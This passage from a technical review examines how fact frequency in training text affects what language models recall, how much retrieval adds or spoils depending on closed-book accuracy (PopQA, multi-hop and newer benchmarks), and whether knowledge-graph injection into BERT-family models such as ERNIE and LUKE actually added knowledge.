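Models may still learn facts from Wikipedia even though its share of the training text is far below 20%. The minimum applies to the frequency of each fact, and a source with fewer facts can repeat each one more often. In one test with the 410-million-parameter model, the researchers kept the biographies' share at 20% but used only 56% of the people. Accuracy over all 1.28 million people rose from near zero to 39.8%, even though the model could learn nothing about the other 44%. With 62.5% of the people, accuracy was near zero.

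The same method worked on real Wikipedia text. Gu and colleagues continued training a 410-million-parameter model on a mixture that included 275,000 Wikipedia biographies, then tested it on birth dates. Removing half the biographies quadrupled the number of facts the model learned. Keeping them all and adding one-line summaries with the name, birth date and occupation increased that number up to twentyfold.

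The invented people all appeared equally often, so they crossed the threshold almost together. Facts in Wikipedia range from constantly repeated to almost unique, so a model of a given size will be above the threshold for some and below it for others. Averaged over many facts, accuracy would therefore rise gradually with frequency, as studies of real training text find.

### Counting mentions in real training text

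In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents relevant to questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, then compared the counts with the closed-book accuracy of open models. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted every document that mentions both Dante and Florence. They used a program to identify the people, places and things named in 2.1 terabytes of text, including the Pile, C4 and Wikipedia.

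Accuracy rose steadily with the number of relevant pre-training documents, meaning those that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when there were around 10 relevant documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. The number of documents that mention only Dante, or only Florence, predicted accuracy much less well, and was unrelated to it for questions whose subject and answer rarely appear together.

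The counts are too high, because a document can mention Dante and Florence without giving his birthplace. The researchers checked one supposedly relevant document by hand for each of 300 questions. Only 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% had some relevant information. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) suggests that such overcounting may be why models seem to learn so slowly in studies of this kind. Its experiments added invented facts to the pre-training data of a 360-million-parameter model, so the true number of mentions was known. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the count, so going from 10 to 100 mentions helped about as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

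#### From correlation to cause

Models might do worse on rare facts because questions about them are harder. Kandpal and colleagues checked this by measuring how often human annotators agreed on the answers in Natural Questions. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, where models did worst. But the annotators had the Wikipedia page in front of them, so this shows only that the questions were clear, not that rare facts are as easy to remember as common ones.

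A retraining experiment gives stronger evidence. The researchers trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, then sampled 100 TriviaQA questions from each range of relevant-document counts, such as 10 to 100. They deleted every document relevant to those questions, about 30% of C4, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model was much less accurate on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Accuracy differed little on questions that had few, because the first model had rarely known the answers.

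The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse in general. Kandpal and colleagues compared the models only on questions whose documents they had removed, so they couldn't separate the effect of shorter training from the effect of removing documents. Comparing the models on untouched questions of similar frequency would have separated them. Still, the drop on well-documented questions was large, and experiments by Chang, Gu and Wei, which control the number of mentions directly, support the same conclusion. The evidence that mentions cause learning is therefore good, though the retraining experiment provides little evidence about rare facts.

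#### Rare in Wikipedia, rare elsewhere

Adding more web text does little to cover facts that Wikipedia rarely mentions. Kandpal and colleagues ranked TriviaQA questions by their number of relevant documents in each of five corpora. The Wikipedia ranking correlated with the other four at 0.87 to 0.91, where 1 would mean identical order. A fact that few Wikipedia articles mention is usually also one that few web pages mention, so a larger crawl mostly adds mentions of facts that are already common.

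Larger models recall rare facts better. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) fits one S-shaped curve to how well 16 models recall scholarly references, based on parameter count and topic frequency. At the low end of the curve, models invent plausible references. Recall then improves steadily before levelling off at the top. Extra size therefore helps most on less common topics, as Gu and colleagues' formula also implies. The curve explains about 60% of the variation in recall.

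### How much of Wikipedia do current models recall?

In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) report that models with 7 to 8 billion parameters recall roughly half of the entities (named people, places and things) sampled from Wikipedia passages. They sampled 20,000 pages, had GPT-4o mini choose up to three important entities from each passage, and tested whether a model could name each one without the passage. In the resulting datasets, the ratio of recalled to unrecalled entities is about 5 to 3 for Llama 3.1 8B, 3 to 2 for Mistral 7B and 1 to 1 for Qwen2.5 7B.

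This estimate is generous because the researchers counted an entity as known if any of three prompts produced the right name or a close match. They used a lenient test to be sure that the entities they labelled unknown really were unknown. They also left out numbers and dates, which make up a large part of an encyclopedia's content.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia pages. It counted a fact as known only if the model usually answered four different questions about it correctly. Two of these asked for the fact in reverse, for example which band first played at a certain club instead of where the band first played. Leading 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro failed on 26% to 34% of the facts when they answered immediately, and on 11% to 12% when they could reason first. Some of these failures were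 on facts the model had stored but could not recall from the question alone.

Rarity still affects recall at this size. Among the facts that Gemini 3 Pro could complete when given the original Wikipedia text, it recalled 84.6% of those from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 63.3% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Kandpal and colleagues extended a trend line for BLOOM and concluded that a model would need more than 10<sup>18</sup> parameters to match people on questions about rare facts. The two tests define rarity differently, but given the 63.3% figure, that forecast now looks much too pessimistic.

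Large models can also get many Wikipedia facts wrong when a test includes only difficult ones. Google's *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) has a set of closed-book questions whose answers all appear in Wikipedia, filtered to keep only those that were difficult for models. Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% on these questions and GPT-5 scored 55.8%, according to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*. These scores are useful for comparing models, but they understate how much of Wikipedia a model retains.

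In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had models write roughly 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory, then checked the claims. On subjects that Wikipedia covers, 68.4% of GPT-5 mini's claims were verifiably true, 1.2% were false, and 30.5% could not be confirmed or refuted. Because the model chose what to write about, these figures measure how reliable the articles are, not how much of Wikipedia they include.

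Closed-book scores also depend on how often a model declines to answer, since a model can score low on facts it would have answered correctly if told to guess. The research group Epoch AI tests models on 1,000 short factual questions that Google and OpenAI developed. Without further instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%, according to Epoch's *SimpleQA Verified*. In August 2026 Epoch began telling models to give their best guess, and the average rate of declining fell from 15% to under 1%.

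## How much does retrieval add when the model already knows the answer?

Retrieved text may help a model correct an answer it would have got wrong, but it may also cause the model to miss a question it would have got right. The net benefit of retrieval is the number of answers it corrects minus the number it spoils.

### Calculating the gain

Let *k* be closed-book accuracy. Let *a* be the accuracy with the knowledge base on questions the model could already answer, and *b* the accuracy with the knowledge base on questions it could not. Overall accuracy with the knowledge base is then *ka* + (1 − *k*)*b*. Subtracting the original accuracy *k* gives the gain:

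$$\text{gain} = (1-k)\,b - k\,(1-a)$$

The term (1 − *k*)*b* is the share of all questions that retrieval corrects, and *k*(1 − *a*) is the share it spoils.

Suppose a system keeps 97% of the answers the model already knew (*a* = 0.97) and supplies 70% of those it did not (*b* = 0.7). Its gain depends on the closed-book accuracy:

| Closed-book accuracy | Corrected (% of all questions) | Spoiled (% of all questions) | Gain in points |
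|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63.0 | 0.3 | 62.7 |
| 50% | 35.0 | 1.5 | 33.5 |
| 80% | 14.0 | 2.4 | 11.6 |
| 98% | 1.4 | 2.9 | −1.5 |

The search and the model's use of the text are equally good in every row, but a developer would measure a gain of 62.7 points on obscure facts and 11.6 on familiar ones. The gain reaches zero when *k* = *b* / (*b* + 1 − *a*), which is about 96% here, and above that point retrieval lowers the score.

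The formula holds exactly for any single test, but *a* and *b* from one test don't carry over to another, because they depend on the questions, the documents and the search. Chance also affects the measured value of *a*. A model that guessed correctly on the closed-book test may guess wrongly on a second attempt, even without documents, and the formula counts this error as caused by retrieval. Running the closed-book test twice would show how large this effect is.

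### PopQA: from famous to obscure subjects

In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues (2022) tested how the gain from retrieval changes with a subject's popularity. They sampled triples from Wikidata, a free database of facts and sister project of Wikipedia, and turned each one into a question with a handwritten template such as "In what city was [name] born?" The resulting dataset, PopQA, has about 14,000 questions on 16 relations. They measured popularity by the monthly page views of the subject's Wikipedia article, which are much easier to collect than counts of mentions in a training corpus and are available even when a developer keeps the corpus private.

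Ten models were tested: four sizes of Meta's OPT, four models from EleutherAI with 1.3 to 20 billion parameters, and two versions of GPT-3. Without retrieval, the better version of GPT-3, davinci-003, answered about 35% of the questions correctly, and EleutherAI's 20-billion-parameter model answered 25%. Accuracy rose with the subject's page views, and larger models did better mainly on popular subjects. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a 6-billion-parameter model scored 15%, the 20-billion-parameter model 16%, and davinci-003 19%. Some of the correct answers were probably guesses, since a person's name often suggests a nationality and models tended to answer "red" when asked for a colour.

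Mallen and colleagues then searched a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia and put the best paragraph in front of each question. They searched with BM25, which matches words, and with Contriever, which compares vectors. Contriever raised davinci-003's accuracy by 7 points. It helped smaller models more, and a 2.7-billion-parameter model with Contriever did better than davinci-003 without it. But on questions about the most popular subjects, davinci-003 did at least as well without the paragraph.

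#### Why the paragraph did harm

The table below divides PopQA's questions by whether davinci-003 answered them correctly with and without Contriever's paragraph. The figures in parentheses show how often the paragraph contained the correct answer.

| | Right with the paragraph | Wrong with the paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Right without it | 24% of questions (83%) | 10% of questions (14%) |
| Wrong without it | 17% of questions (88%) | 49% of questions (11%) |

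Retrieval corrected the model's answers to 17% of the questions and spoiled its answers to 10%, a net gain of 7 points. In the formula, *k* was 0.34, *b* was 0.26 and *a* was 0.71, so retrieval spoiled almost three in ten of the answers the model knew.

Poor search caused most of the losses. The retrieved paragraph contained the correct answer for only 42% of questions. Based on the table's figures, retrieval raised accuracy from about 51% to 84% on those questions and lowered it from about 22% to 10% on the rest. Davinci-003 often relied on an unhelpful paragraph instead of its own correct answer.

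This happens with any subject, but it does the most harm on popular ones, because a model already knows most of the answers. Retrieval can fix only a few errors there, while many right answers are at risk, so it can lower the score on questions about a famous film director even though it helps with an obscure one.

#### Searching only when the subject is obscure

As a remedy, Mallen and colleagues proposed adaptive retrieval, in which the system searches only if the subject's page views fall below a threshold. For each relation, they chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on a development set, a group of questions kept for tuning.

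The best adaptive system answered 46.5% of PopQA correctly, 5.3 points more than any system that treated all questions alike. It combined Contriever with GenRead, in which the model writes its own background text before answering. With BM25 as the search program, davinci-003 needed to search for only 40% of the questions, and adaptive retrieval cut the cost of using GPT-3 by about half. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gained little, because they knew so few answers that using the retrieved paragraph was nearly always better, and at the best thresholds they searched almost every time.

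Page views measure how popular a subject is, but a famous person's biography also contains obscure facts. In *Retrieval Helps or Hurts?*, Maekawa, Iso and colleagues (2024) therefore built WiTQA, a test that varies the popularity of both the entity and the relation. They found that larger models recall popular facts well but do worse than a search program when a particular entity and relation rarely occur together. A model may recall where Dante was born but not who his father was, and a threshold based on Dante's page views would treat both questions the same way.

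### The same method on old and new facts

In "Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?", Ovadia and colleagues tested the same retrieval method on subjects covered in the models' training text and on events after their training cutoffs. The familiar subjects were anatomy, astronomy, college biology, college chemistry and prehistory, tested with multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU. For each subject and for the new events, they collected Wikipedia articles, split them into passages and gave the model up to five passages that best matched the question.

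| Percent correct | Exams, no retrieval | Exams, retrieval | Gain | New events, no retrieval | New events, retrieval | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 60.9 | 67.3 | 6.4 | 48.1 | 87.5 | 39.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 39.8 | 46.2 | 6.4 | 35.3 | 58.5 | 23.2 |
| Orca 2 7B | 56.9 | 62.9 | 6.0 | 45.6 | 87.6 | 42.0 |

The exam columns are averages over the five subjects, without worked examples in the prompt.

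Retrieval also helped on the familiar subjects, raising the score in all 30 comparisons across three models and five subjects, with and without worked examples. The largest gain was in anatomy, where Mistral went from 55.6% to 68.1%. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit, because the researchers tried different numbers of passages and reported the best score for each case. For example, Orca 2 scored 60.7% in anatomy without retrieval and 63.7% with the best number of passages, but only 60.0% with three passages and 58.5% with four.

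Prior knowledge explains only part of the difference in gain between the old and new facts. Mistral's closed-book accuracy was 13 points higher on the exams than on the new events. By the formula, each extra point of *k* reduces the gain by *b* + (1 − *a*) points, which is normally less than one, so prior knowledge would account for fewer than 13 of the 33 points between Mistral's two gains. The rest must come from differences in *a* and *b*, which may be due to the test design. GPT-4 wrote the event questions from the passages that the system later searched, so a passage with the answer always existed. The exam questions came from elsewhere, and the collected Wikipedia articles may not have answered them.

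Ovadia and colleagues also tried adding the knowledge by training the models further on the same articles. On the new events, this raised Mistral's score only from 48.1% to 50.4%, or to 58.8% when the training text included ten rewordings of each passage. Llama 2 fell from 35.3% to 21.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing. For all three models, retrieval alone worked better on the new events than retrieval combined with further training.

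### How much newer models gain

If the supplied text always contains the answer and the model always uses it, *a* and *b* are both 1 and the gain is 1 − *k*. *RAGStress* (2026) comes close to this case. Five models correctly answered between 42.3% and 86.7% of 700 MMLU questions without documents, and between 98.6% and 100% with clean documents. The weakest model gained more than 55 points and the strongest about 13, although they used the text almost equally well.

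The pattern is similar when the system has to find the documents itself. In *IRB*, Do, Taleka and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 questions from sentences in recent Wikipedia articles. The system searched the web pages those sentences cite and gave the models the five best matches. The table shows results for five of the eight models on questions that need a single fact.

| Percent correct | No documents | Five retrieved documents | Gain |
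|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.4 | 83.5 | 44.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 28.3 | 82.5 | 54.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.1 | 75.2 | 62.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 12.9 | 81.0 | 68.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7.7 | 73.5 | 65.8 |

Without documents, GPT-5 answered five times as many questions correctly as Llama 4 Scout. With documents, the difference between them was 10 points. Retrieval also helped GPT-5 more on subjects where it scored lower without documents. It added 27 points in science and technology, where GPT-5 scored 58.2% without documents, and 51 points in culture, where it scored 29.8%.

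In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) let nine models search an August 2025 copy of Wikipedia up to ten times per question. Across three groups of answerable questions, search improved accuracy less when the models were already more accurate without it. It added 19.5 percentage points where average accuracy without search was 40.7%, 14.5 points where it was 50.8%, and 6.8 points where it was 73.8%.

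Search also had drawbacks that an accuracy score on answerable questions does not measure. The computation used per correct response, counting generated text, input text and searches, doubled on average when the models could search. The models also became worse at recognising questions that have no answer, such as who will win a future World Cup. They declined to answer 54.7% of such questions without search and 47.7% with it. One model, OpenAI's o4-mini, gained most of its accuracy from the first search and stopped improving after about seven, but it kept searching when allowed to.

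A strong model may gain almost nothing from retrieval even when it has plenty of room to improve. *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026) compares models on 250 questions about inertial confinement fusion, a method of producing fusion energy by compressing small fuel capsules, with answers scored by a panel of judges. Retrieval raised the average score of Gemma 4, an open model from Google, from 34.7 to 48.5. It raised GPT-5.4's score only from 63.2 to 63.9, or to 64.5 with another search system. GPT-5.4 was still 37 points below a perfect score, so the retrieved text evidently didn't supply what its weaker answers were missing.

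Other results also show that a model's gain from retrieval depends on more than its closed-book accuracy. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, MiniMax M2.5 had the highest closed-book score and gained 28.5 points from search, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 20.4% closed-book and gained 49.4 points.

### Questions that need several facts

Multi-hop questions require a model to connect several facts. A model might know one of the facts and need to look up another. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Reasoning Do Retrieval-Augmented Models Add beyond LLMs?*, tested this with 2,869 questions about recent research papers in artificial intelligence, public policy and bioinformatics. They used a language model to extract a knowledge graph, a network of triples, from the papers. They then sampled paths through the graph and, for each path, had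 a model write a question whose answer lay at the end.

Closed-book accuracy ranged from 23% to 44% when models answered directly. The table shows the results on the artificial intelligence papers for three of the four models. In the "neighbouring triples" column, the prompt included every fact one step away from the entities in the question.

| Percent correct | No retrieval | Text passages | Neighbouring triples | Both |
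|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.8 | 43.7 | 27.6 | 49.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 27.1 | 50.4 | 22.7 | 50.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.1 | 38.3 | 22.6 | 43.7 |

DeepSeek V3.2 had the highest closed-book score and gained least from passages. On the policy papers, passages lowered its score from 43.6% to 41.8%. Neighbouring triples alone lowered all three scores in the table, probably because most of the triples were irrelevant to the question, but they helped DeepSeek and Llama when the prompt also contained passages.

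One round of text search helped much less when the question needed several hops. Qwen2.5's closed-book score was about the same on single-fact questions (21.2%) as on the hardest multi-hop questions (17.7%). Adding passages raised the single-fact score to 53.6%, but the multi-hop score only to 29.3%. Since *k* was similar, the difference comes almost entirely from *b*. Methods that search the graph step by step did better, and the best, EvoReasoner, reached 53.5% on the hardest questions.

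That result probably overstates the advantage of graphs. The methods searched the same graph the researchers used to write the questions, so each multi-hop question had a matching path. EvoReasoner also comes from the same earlier work as the program that built the graph.

Retrieved passages clearly hurt accuracy on questions that change one detail and ask how the result would differ. On the policy papers, Qwen2.5 answered 68.6% of these questions correctly without passages and 23.4% with them. Such questions mostly test reasoning, so the passages could add little.

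In *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*, Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues (2026) found that models gained more from searching repeatedly than from being given exactly the right paragraphs. They tested eleven models on 1,186 chemistry questions that took one to four hops to answer. Average accuracy was 37.2% without documents, 69.1% with the right paragraphs, and 80.9% when the model could search up to five times and revise a partial answer after each search.

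Gold-context accuracy is not always the most that retrieval can achieve. GPT-4o scored 56.3% when it had to answer immediately from the right paragraphs, 78.1% when the prompt told it to reason step by step, and 82.0% with repeated searches, so part of the difference came from the prompt. A test that compares closed-book answers with answers from documents should give the model the same opportunity to reason in both cases, or the gain will include the benefit of reasoning.

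### Has the popularity threshold moved?

The largest current models probably recall many more obscure facts than davinci-003 did. One sign of this is Gemini 3 Pro's high score on the closed-book questions in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, all of which five strong open models had got wrong. Smaller models have not caught up. GPT-5 mini answered 16.0% of the questions correctly, although it declined to answer two thirds of them.

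Newer models also know more of the answers on an existing test. Lin and colleagues gave three Qwen models the same film and sports questions, written in March 2024. The models had training cutoffs of June 2023, October 2023 and mid-2024. Their closed-book accuracy on the film questions was 24.4%, 34.3% and 43.9% respectively, even though the newest model was less than half the size of the other two. If *a* and *b* stay the same, a knowledge base tested on these questions will appear to add less with each newer model.

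GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2, like Gemini 3 Pro, still recall more about popular subjects than about obscure ones. *Beyond Questions* (2026) divides 600 entities into three groups by the number of facts that Wikidata lists for them. GPT-5.4 produced 24% of the known facts about the least popular group and 39% of those about the most popular. DeepSeek V3.2 produced 26% and 36%.

The threshold for using retrieval also depends on how often retrieval turns a correct answer into a wrong one. Astaraki and colleagues measured this by counting questions that a model answered correctly without documents and incorrectly after searching. The average loss was 6.7% of the known answers, ranging from 2.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 14.1% for Mistral Large, a model from early 2024. From these losses and the overall scores, we can calculate *b* and the closed-book accuracy at which retrieval would stop helping.

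| Percent | *k* | *a* | *b* | Gain in points | Break-even *k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 davinci-003, PopQA | 34 | 71 | 26 | 7 | 47 |
| Mistral Large, chemistry | 32 | 86 | 70 | 43 | 83 |
| Average of eleven models, chemistry | 37 | 93 | 74 | 44 | 92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, chemistry | 40 | 97 | 82 | 48 | 96 |

With the 2022 system, retrieval stopped helping once the model could answer about half of a group of questions from memory, compared with 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The comparison is rough because the tests cover different subjects and the newer systems could search several times. It also assumes that *a* and *b* would stay the same on easier questions. Still, better search and better use of the results have made retrieval worthwhile for much better-known facts. Models have also learned more facts, which tends to lower the popularity threshold below which retrieval helps. None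 of these studies recalculates the PopQA threshold for a current model, so the net effect is unclear.

Good search can supply most of what a model doesn't know about obscure subjects. In *In-Cell Learning* (2026), models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters answered 97% to 99% of PopQA questions about rarely viewed subjects when they could search a clean index of sentences that state the facts. Retrieval did worse when the index contained larger chunks of text, as a commercial system's usually would. The clean index made the task unusually easy because its sentences contained the answers in exactly the form the test expected.

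### Does retrieval still harm answers about popular facts?

Retrieval can still make models get well-known facts wrong, but strong recent models lose few correct answers this way. Do and colleagues took the questions each model could answer without retrieval and split them by whether the search had found all the right documents. GPT-5 still answered 96.9% of its questions correctly when the search succeeded and 87.9% when it failed. The figures were 93.7% and 68.2% for Llama 3.3 70B, and 97.4% and 68.9% for GPT-4.1. Models trained to reason before answering generally handled failed searches better than models that answer directly.

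The wording of the prompt can also make retrieval harmful. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) describes a system instructed to answer only from the supplied text. The model answered 83.7% of questions about well-known people and organisations correctly without any text, but scored about six points lower with retrieved text. Asked which team the American football player Colin Kaepernick had played for, it answered correctly without documents but replied that it lacked enough information when the search failed to find the answer. When the researchers supplied three true but irrelevant passages, it declined to answer in all 147 runs. The model was following its instructions, and a company that needs every answer to rest on its own documents may prefer this behaviour. For general questions, though, the instruction prevents the model from using what it already knows whenever the search fails.

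Permission to ignore the documents may not be enough for a small model. Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, tested models with 360 million to 8 billion parameters on questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. A 3-billion-parameter model scored 19.5% without retrieval, 12.0% when the prompt told it to use the text, and 12.5% when the prompt let it rely on its own knowledge instead. For a 7-billion-parameter model, Pandey used the same formula for the gain as above. Retrieval corrected 8.0% of the unknown answers and spoiled 51.2% of the known ones:

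$$0.815 \times 8.0 - 0.185 \times 51.2 \approx -3.0$$

Pandey's test is too weak to support the conclusion that small models cannot make good use of retrieved text. The search covered only about 2% of English Wikipedia and found a passage containing the answer among its top five results for 16.3% of the questions. In a second test, each model received a passage chosen because it contained the answer's wording, and the 7-billion-parameter model still answered only 14.6% of the previously unknown questions. But a passage that mentions Florence need not say that Dante was born there, and with so little of Wikipedia available, many of the passages were probably about something else. The scoring also required an exact match, which penalises correct answers with extra words. The small models in "In-Cell Learning" received sentences that did state the facts, and used them almost perfectly.

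Wrong text does more damage than unhelpful text. In RAGStress, changes to the documents' meaning overturned 25% to 72% of the answers that models got right with clean documents, while changes that only made the documents less useful overturned fewer than 10%. Knowing more did not reliably protect a model. In the closed-book test, one model scored 4.5 points higher than another, but it scored 45 points lower with corrupted documents.

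## Did training knowledge graphs into models add knowledge?

Starting in 2019, several research groups injected facts from knowledge graphs into BERT-family models and typically reported gains of one to four points on language tests. In later experiments, researchers replaced the relevant facts with random ones and got nearly the same scores on most tests, so the gains are weak evidence that the models used the facts.

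### How the early systems add facts

ERNIE, K-BERT, KnowBERT and LUKE all add information about the people, places and things that a text mentions. They usually start with entity linking, in which a program matches a name in the text to an entry in a knowledge base. For "Florence", it has to determine whether the text means the city or a person. The systems differ in what they add after this step.

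Zhang, Han and colleagues (2019), in *ERNIE*, represent each entity as a vector of 100 numbers. They took 5 million entities and 24 million triples from Wikidata and computed the vectors with TransE. This method tries to make the vector of a triple's subject, plus the vector of its relation, equal the vector of its object:

$$v_{\text{Dante}} + v_{\text{born in}} \approx v_{\text{Florence}}$$

ERNIE has twelve layers. The lower six process only the words, as BERT does. Each of the upper six combines the vector *w* of a word with the vector *e* of the entity linked to it:

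$$h = \sigma(W_t\,w + W_e\,e + b)$$

Here $W_t$, $W_e$ and *b* are weights that the model learns, and σ is a simple non-linear function. The layer uses *h* to compute new vectors for the word and the entity. Zhang and colleagues trained this model for one pass over English Wikipedia. They trained it to restore hidden words, as in BERT's training, and hidden links between words and entities. To prepare it for linking errors, they hid 15% of the links and attached a random entity to another 5%.

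*K-BERT* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) adds words instead of vectors. It looks up each entity named in a sentence and inserts the entity's triples after the name, so that "Tim Cook is visiting Beijing" begins "Tim Cook CEO Apple is visiting". To limit the confusion, K-BERT keeps the original words' position numbers, so the model still treats "is" as the word after "Cook", and lets the inserted words directly influence only the name they describe. It loads BERT's weights unchanged and first uses the knowledge graph in fine-tuning, when developers train the model for a particular task.

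*Knowledge Enhanced Contextual Word Representations* (2019) presents KnowBERT, which includes an entity linker trained as part of the model. KnowBERT inserts entity vectors between the tenth and eleventh of BERT's twelve layers. One version uses vectors for Wikipedia entities, another for entries in the dictionary database WordNet, and a third for both.

*LUKE* (2020) describes a model that takes entities as input items alongside words. LUKE starts from RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT, and continues training on Wikipedia text with some words and entities hidden. It uses different weights for words and entities when calculating how strongly one input item should influence another.

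All of these systems began with models already trained on Wikipedia. Google used English Wikipedia for BERT and Chinese Wikipedia for the Chinese version that K-BERT extends, and RoBERTa's training text also included Wikipedia. Many of the added facts came from Wikipedia or related sources such as Wikidata, but the models hadn't necessarily learned them. BERT got most of the birthplaces wrong in the test by Petroni and colleagues, so a knowledge graph could still add many facts.

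As a control, the researchers in the LUKE paper trained RoBERTa further on LUKE's Wikipedia text without the entities. They measured F1, a score out of 100 that combines how much of a model's answer is right with how much of the right answer it finds. On the reading test SQuAD, the extra training raised RoBERTa's F1 only from 94.6 to 94.7. LUKE scored 95.0, but a version without its separate weights for words and entities also scored 94.7, so neither more Wikipedia text nor the entity inputs made a noticeable difference on this test. On a test of recognising names, extra training on the text again added only 0.1 points, while LUKE gained 1.9, and the version without the separate weights kept most of that gain.

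### Relevant facts, random facts and noise

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks*, tested whether the relevant facts caused the reported gains. They kept each system's design and changed only what it injected, using either the facts that matched the text or random entries from the same knowledge base. In some tests they also tried random numbers (Gaussian noise). They used the same kind of input in fine-tuning and in testing.

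The experiments covered the four systems above and KeBioLM, a biomedical one, on 12 datasets. Fu and colleagues ran each condition five times with different random seeds. The table shows average F1 scores, except for KnowBERT, where the figures are accuracy. They give no score for KnowBERT without injection.

| System and test | Published score without injection | Relevant facts | Random facts | Noise |
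|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE, Open Entity | 73.56 | 75.33 | 75.37 | 75.07 |
| ERNIE, TACRED | 66.00 | 63.79 | 63.73 | Not tested |
| ERNIE, FewRel | 84.89 | 87.87 | 85.62 | Not tested |
| LUKE, SQuAD | 90.9 | 92.34 | 92.39 | 92.33 |
| K-BERT, medical names | 92.5 | 94.00 | 93.89 | 93.79 |
| K-BERT, financial names | 86.1 | 87.49 | 87.35 | 87.15 |
| KnowBERT, word senses | Not given | 69.53 | 69.25 | Not tested |

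In the Open Entity test, a model assigns broad types such as "person" to a name in a sentence. Models scored 0.04 points higher with random facts than with relevant ones, but scores varied by 0.3 to 0.4 points between runs. On KeBioLM's five biomedical tests, random facts gave better results than relevant ones on two, worse results on two and the same result on one. TACRED, which asks for the relation between two entities in a sentence, is weaker evidence because ERNIE's scores on it varied by 3.6 points between runs.

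Fu and colleagues also took a trained ERNIE model and replaced the relevant entities with random ones at test time. On TACRED, more than 99.6% of its predictions stayed the same. So the model's predictions barely depended on which entities it received, perhaps partly because its original training had included random entities to prepare it for linking errors.

#### The exception

On FewRel, which also asks for the relation between two entities, relevant facts raised the score by 2.25 points over random ones. In the ERNIE paper, Zhang and colleagues report 88.32 with the full system and 85.79 when they left out the entities during fine-tuning. The lower score is almost the same as Fu's score with random entities. Most of ERNIE's published gain over BERT on this test therefore depended on the right entities.

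Fu and colleagues call this result risky because the entity vectors may contain the correct answers. FewRel's relations come from Wikidata, and TransE arranges its vectors so that the difference between two entities' vectors represents their relation. Zhang and colleagues had anticipated this problem and removed the related facts from the graph before training. If the rerun used those vectors, any leak must have come from other facts about the same entities. Either way, the result shows that relevant facts can matter when a test depends on them. FewRel also had only 100 training examples per relation, so the model had little else to learn from.

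#### The missing baseline

Fu and colleagues took the scores for models without injection from earlier papers instead of rerunning those models. Their experiments therefore can't show how much injection of any kind, even of noise, improves a score, because differences between set-ups are large enough to matter. On TACRED, ERNIE scored 67.97 in its original paper but 63.79 in the rerun. On Open Entity, it scored 75.56 in the original paper and 75.33 in the rerun, while *What Has Been Enhanced in my Knowledge-Enhanced Language Model?* (Hou, Fu and Sachan, 2022) reported 73.19. That range is wider than ERNIE's whole gain over BERT.

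The baseline for SQuAD is also the wrong model, because it is a large BERT and LUKE starts from RoBERTa. In the LUKE paper, RoBERTa scored 94.6 without injected knowledge, higher than any LUKE score in the rerun. The comparison between relevant and random facts does not have this problem, because Fu and colleagues ran both conditions themselves.

Fu and colleagues suggest that knowledge injection may work like data augmentation, which varies the training examples so that a model doesn't memorise them too closely. With ERNIE on Open Entity, relevant facts, random facts and noise all reduced overfitting, measured as the gap between the model's error on training examples and on new ones. They offer this only as a hypothesis, and testing it properly would require rerunning BERT in the same set-up.

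#### Fewer and simpler facts

As a remedy, Fu and colleagues injected less information, adding one short triple per entity to the end of the sentence. Each triple gave the entity's type and a broader concept, such as (Grumpy Cat, cat, animal). On FewRel, BERT scored 87.34 with these triples and 83.43 with random ones. This gap of 3.91 points is wider than ERNIE's only because the random triples did more harm. With the relevant triples, BERT scored slightly below ERNIE's 87.87.

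They also tried the idea with ChatGPT on 50 TACRED questions. It answered 44 correctly without triples, 44 with ordinary Wikidata triples and 46 with the simpler ones. A difference of two questions is too small to support a conclusion.

### How much of the graph reached the model

Hou and colleagues looked for the injected facts inside the model. Their method compares an entity's vector before and after injection. If the model has learned that Dante was born in Florence, his new vector should contain something of Florence's. They train a small network to reconstruct the new vector as a mixture of the old vectors of the entity and its neighbours in the knowledge graph. Leaving out some learned transformations, the mixture is:

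$$\text{Dante}_{\text{after}} \approx a_0\,\text{Dante}_{\text{before}} + a_1\,\text{Florence}_{\text{before}} + a_2\,\text{Beatrice}_{\text{before}} + \dots$$

The shares $a_0$, $a_1$, $a_2$ and so on add up to 1. The researchers count a triple as integrated if its neighbour's share is above 0.1. If the entity's own share $a_0$ is above 0.9, injection hardly changed its vector, and if it is below 0.1, the old information has been lost.

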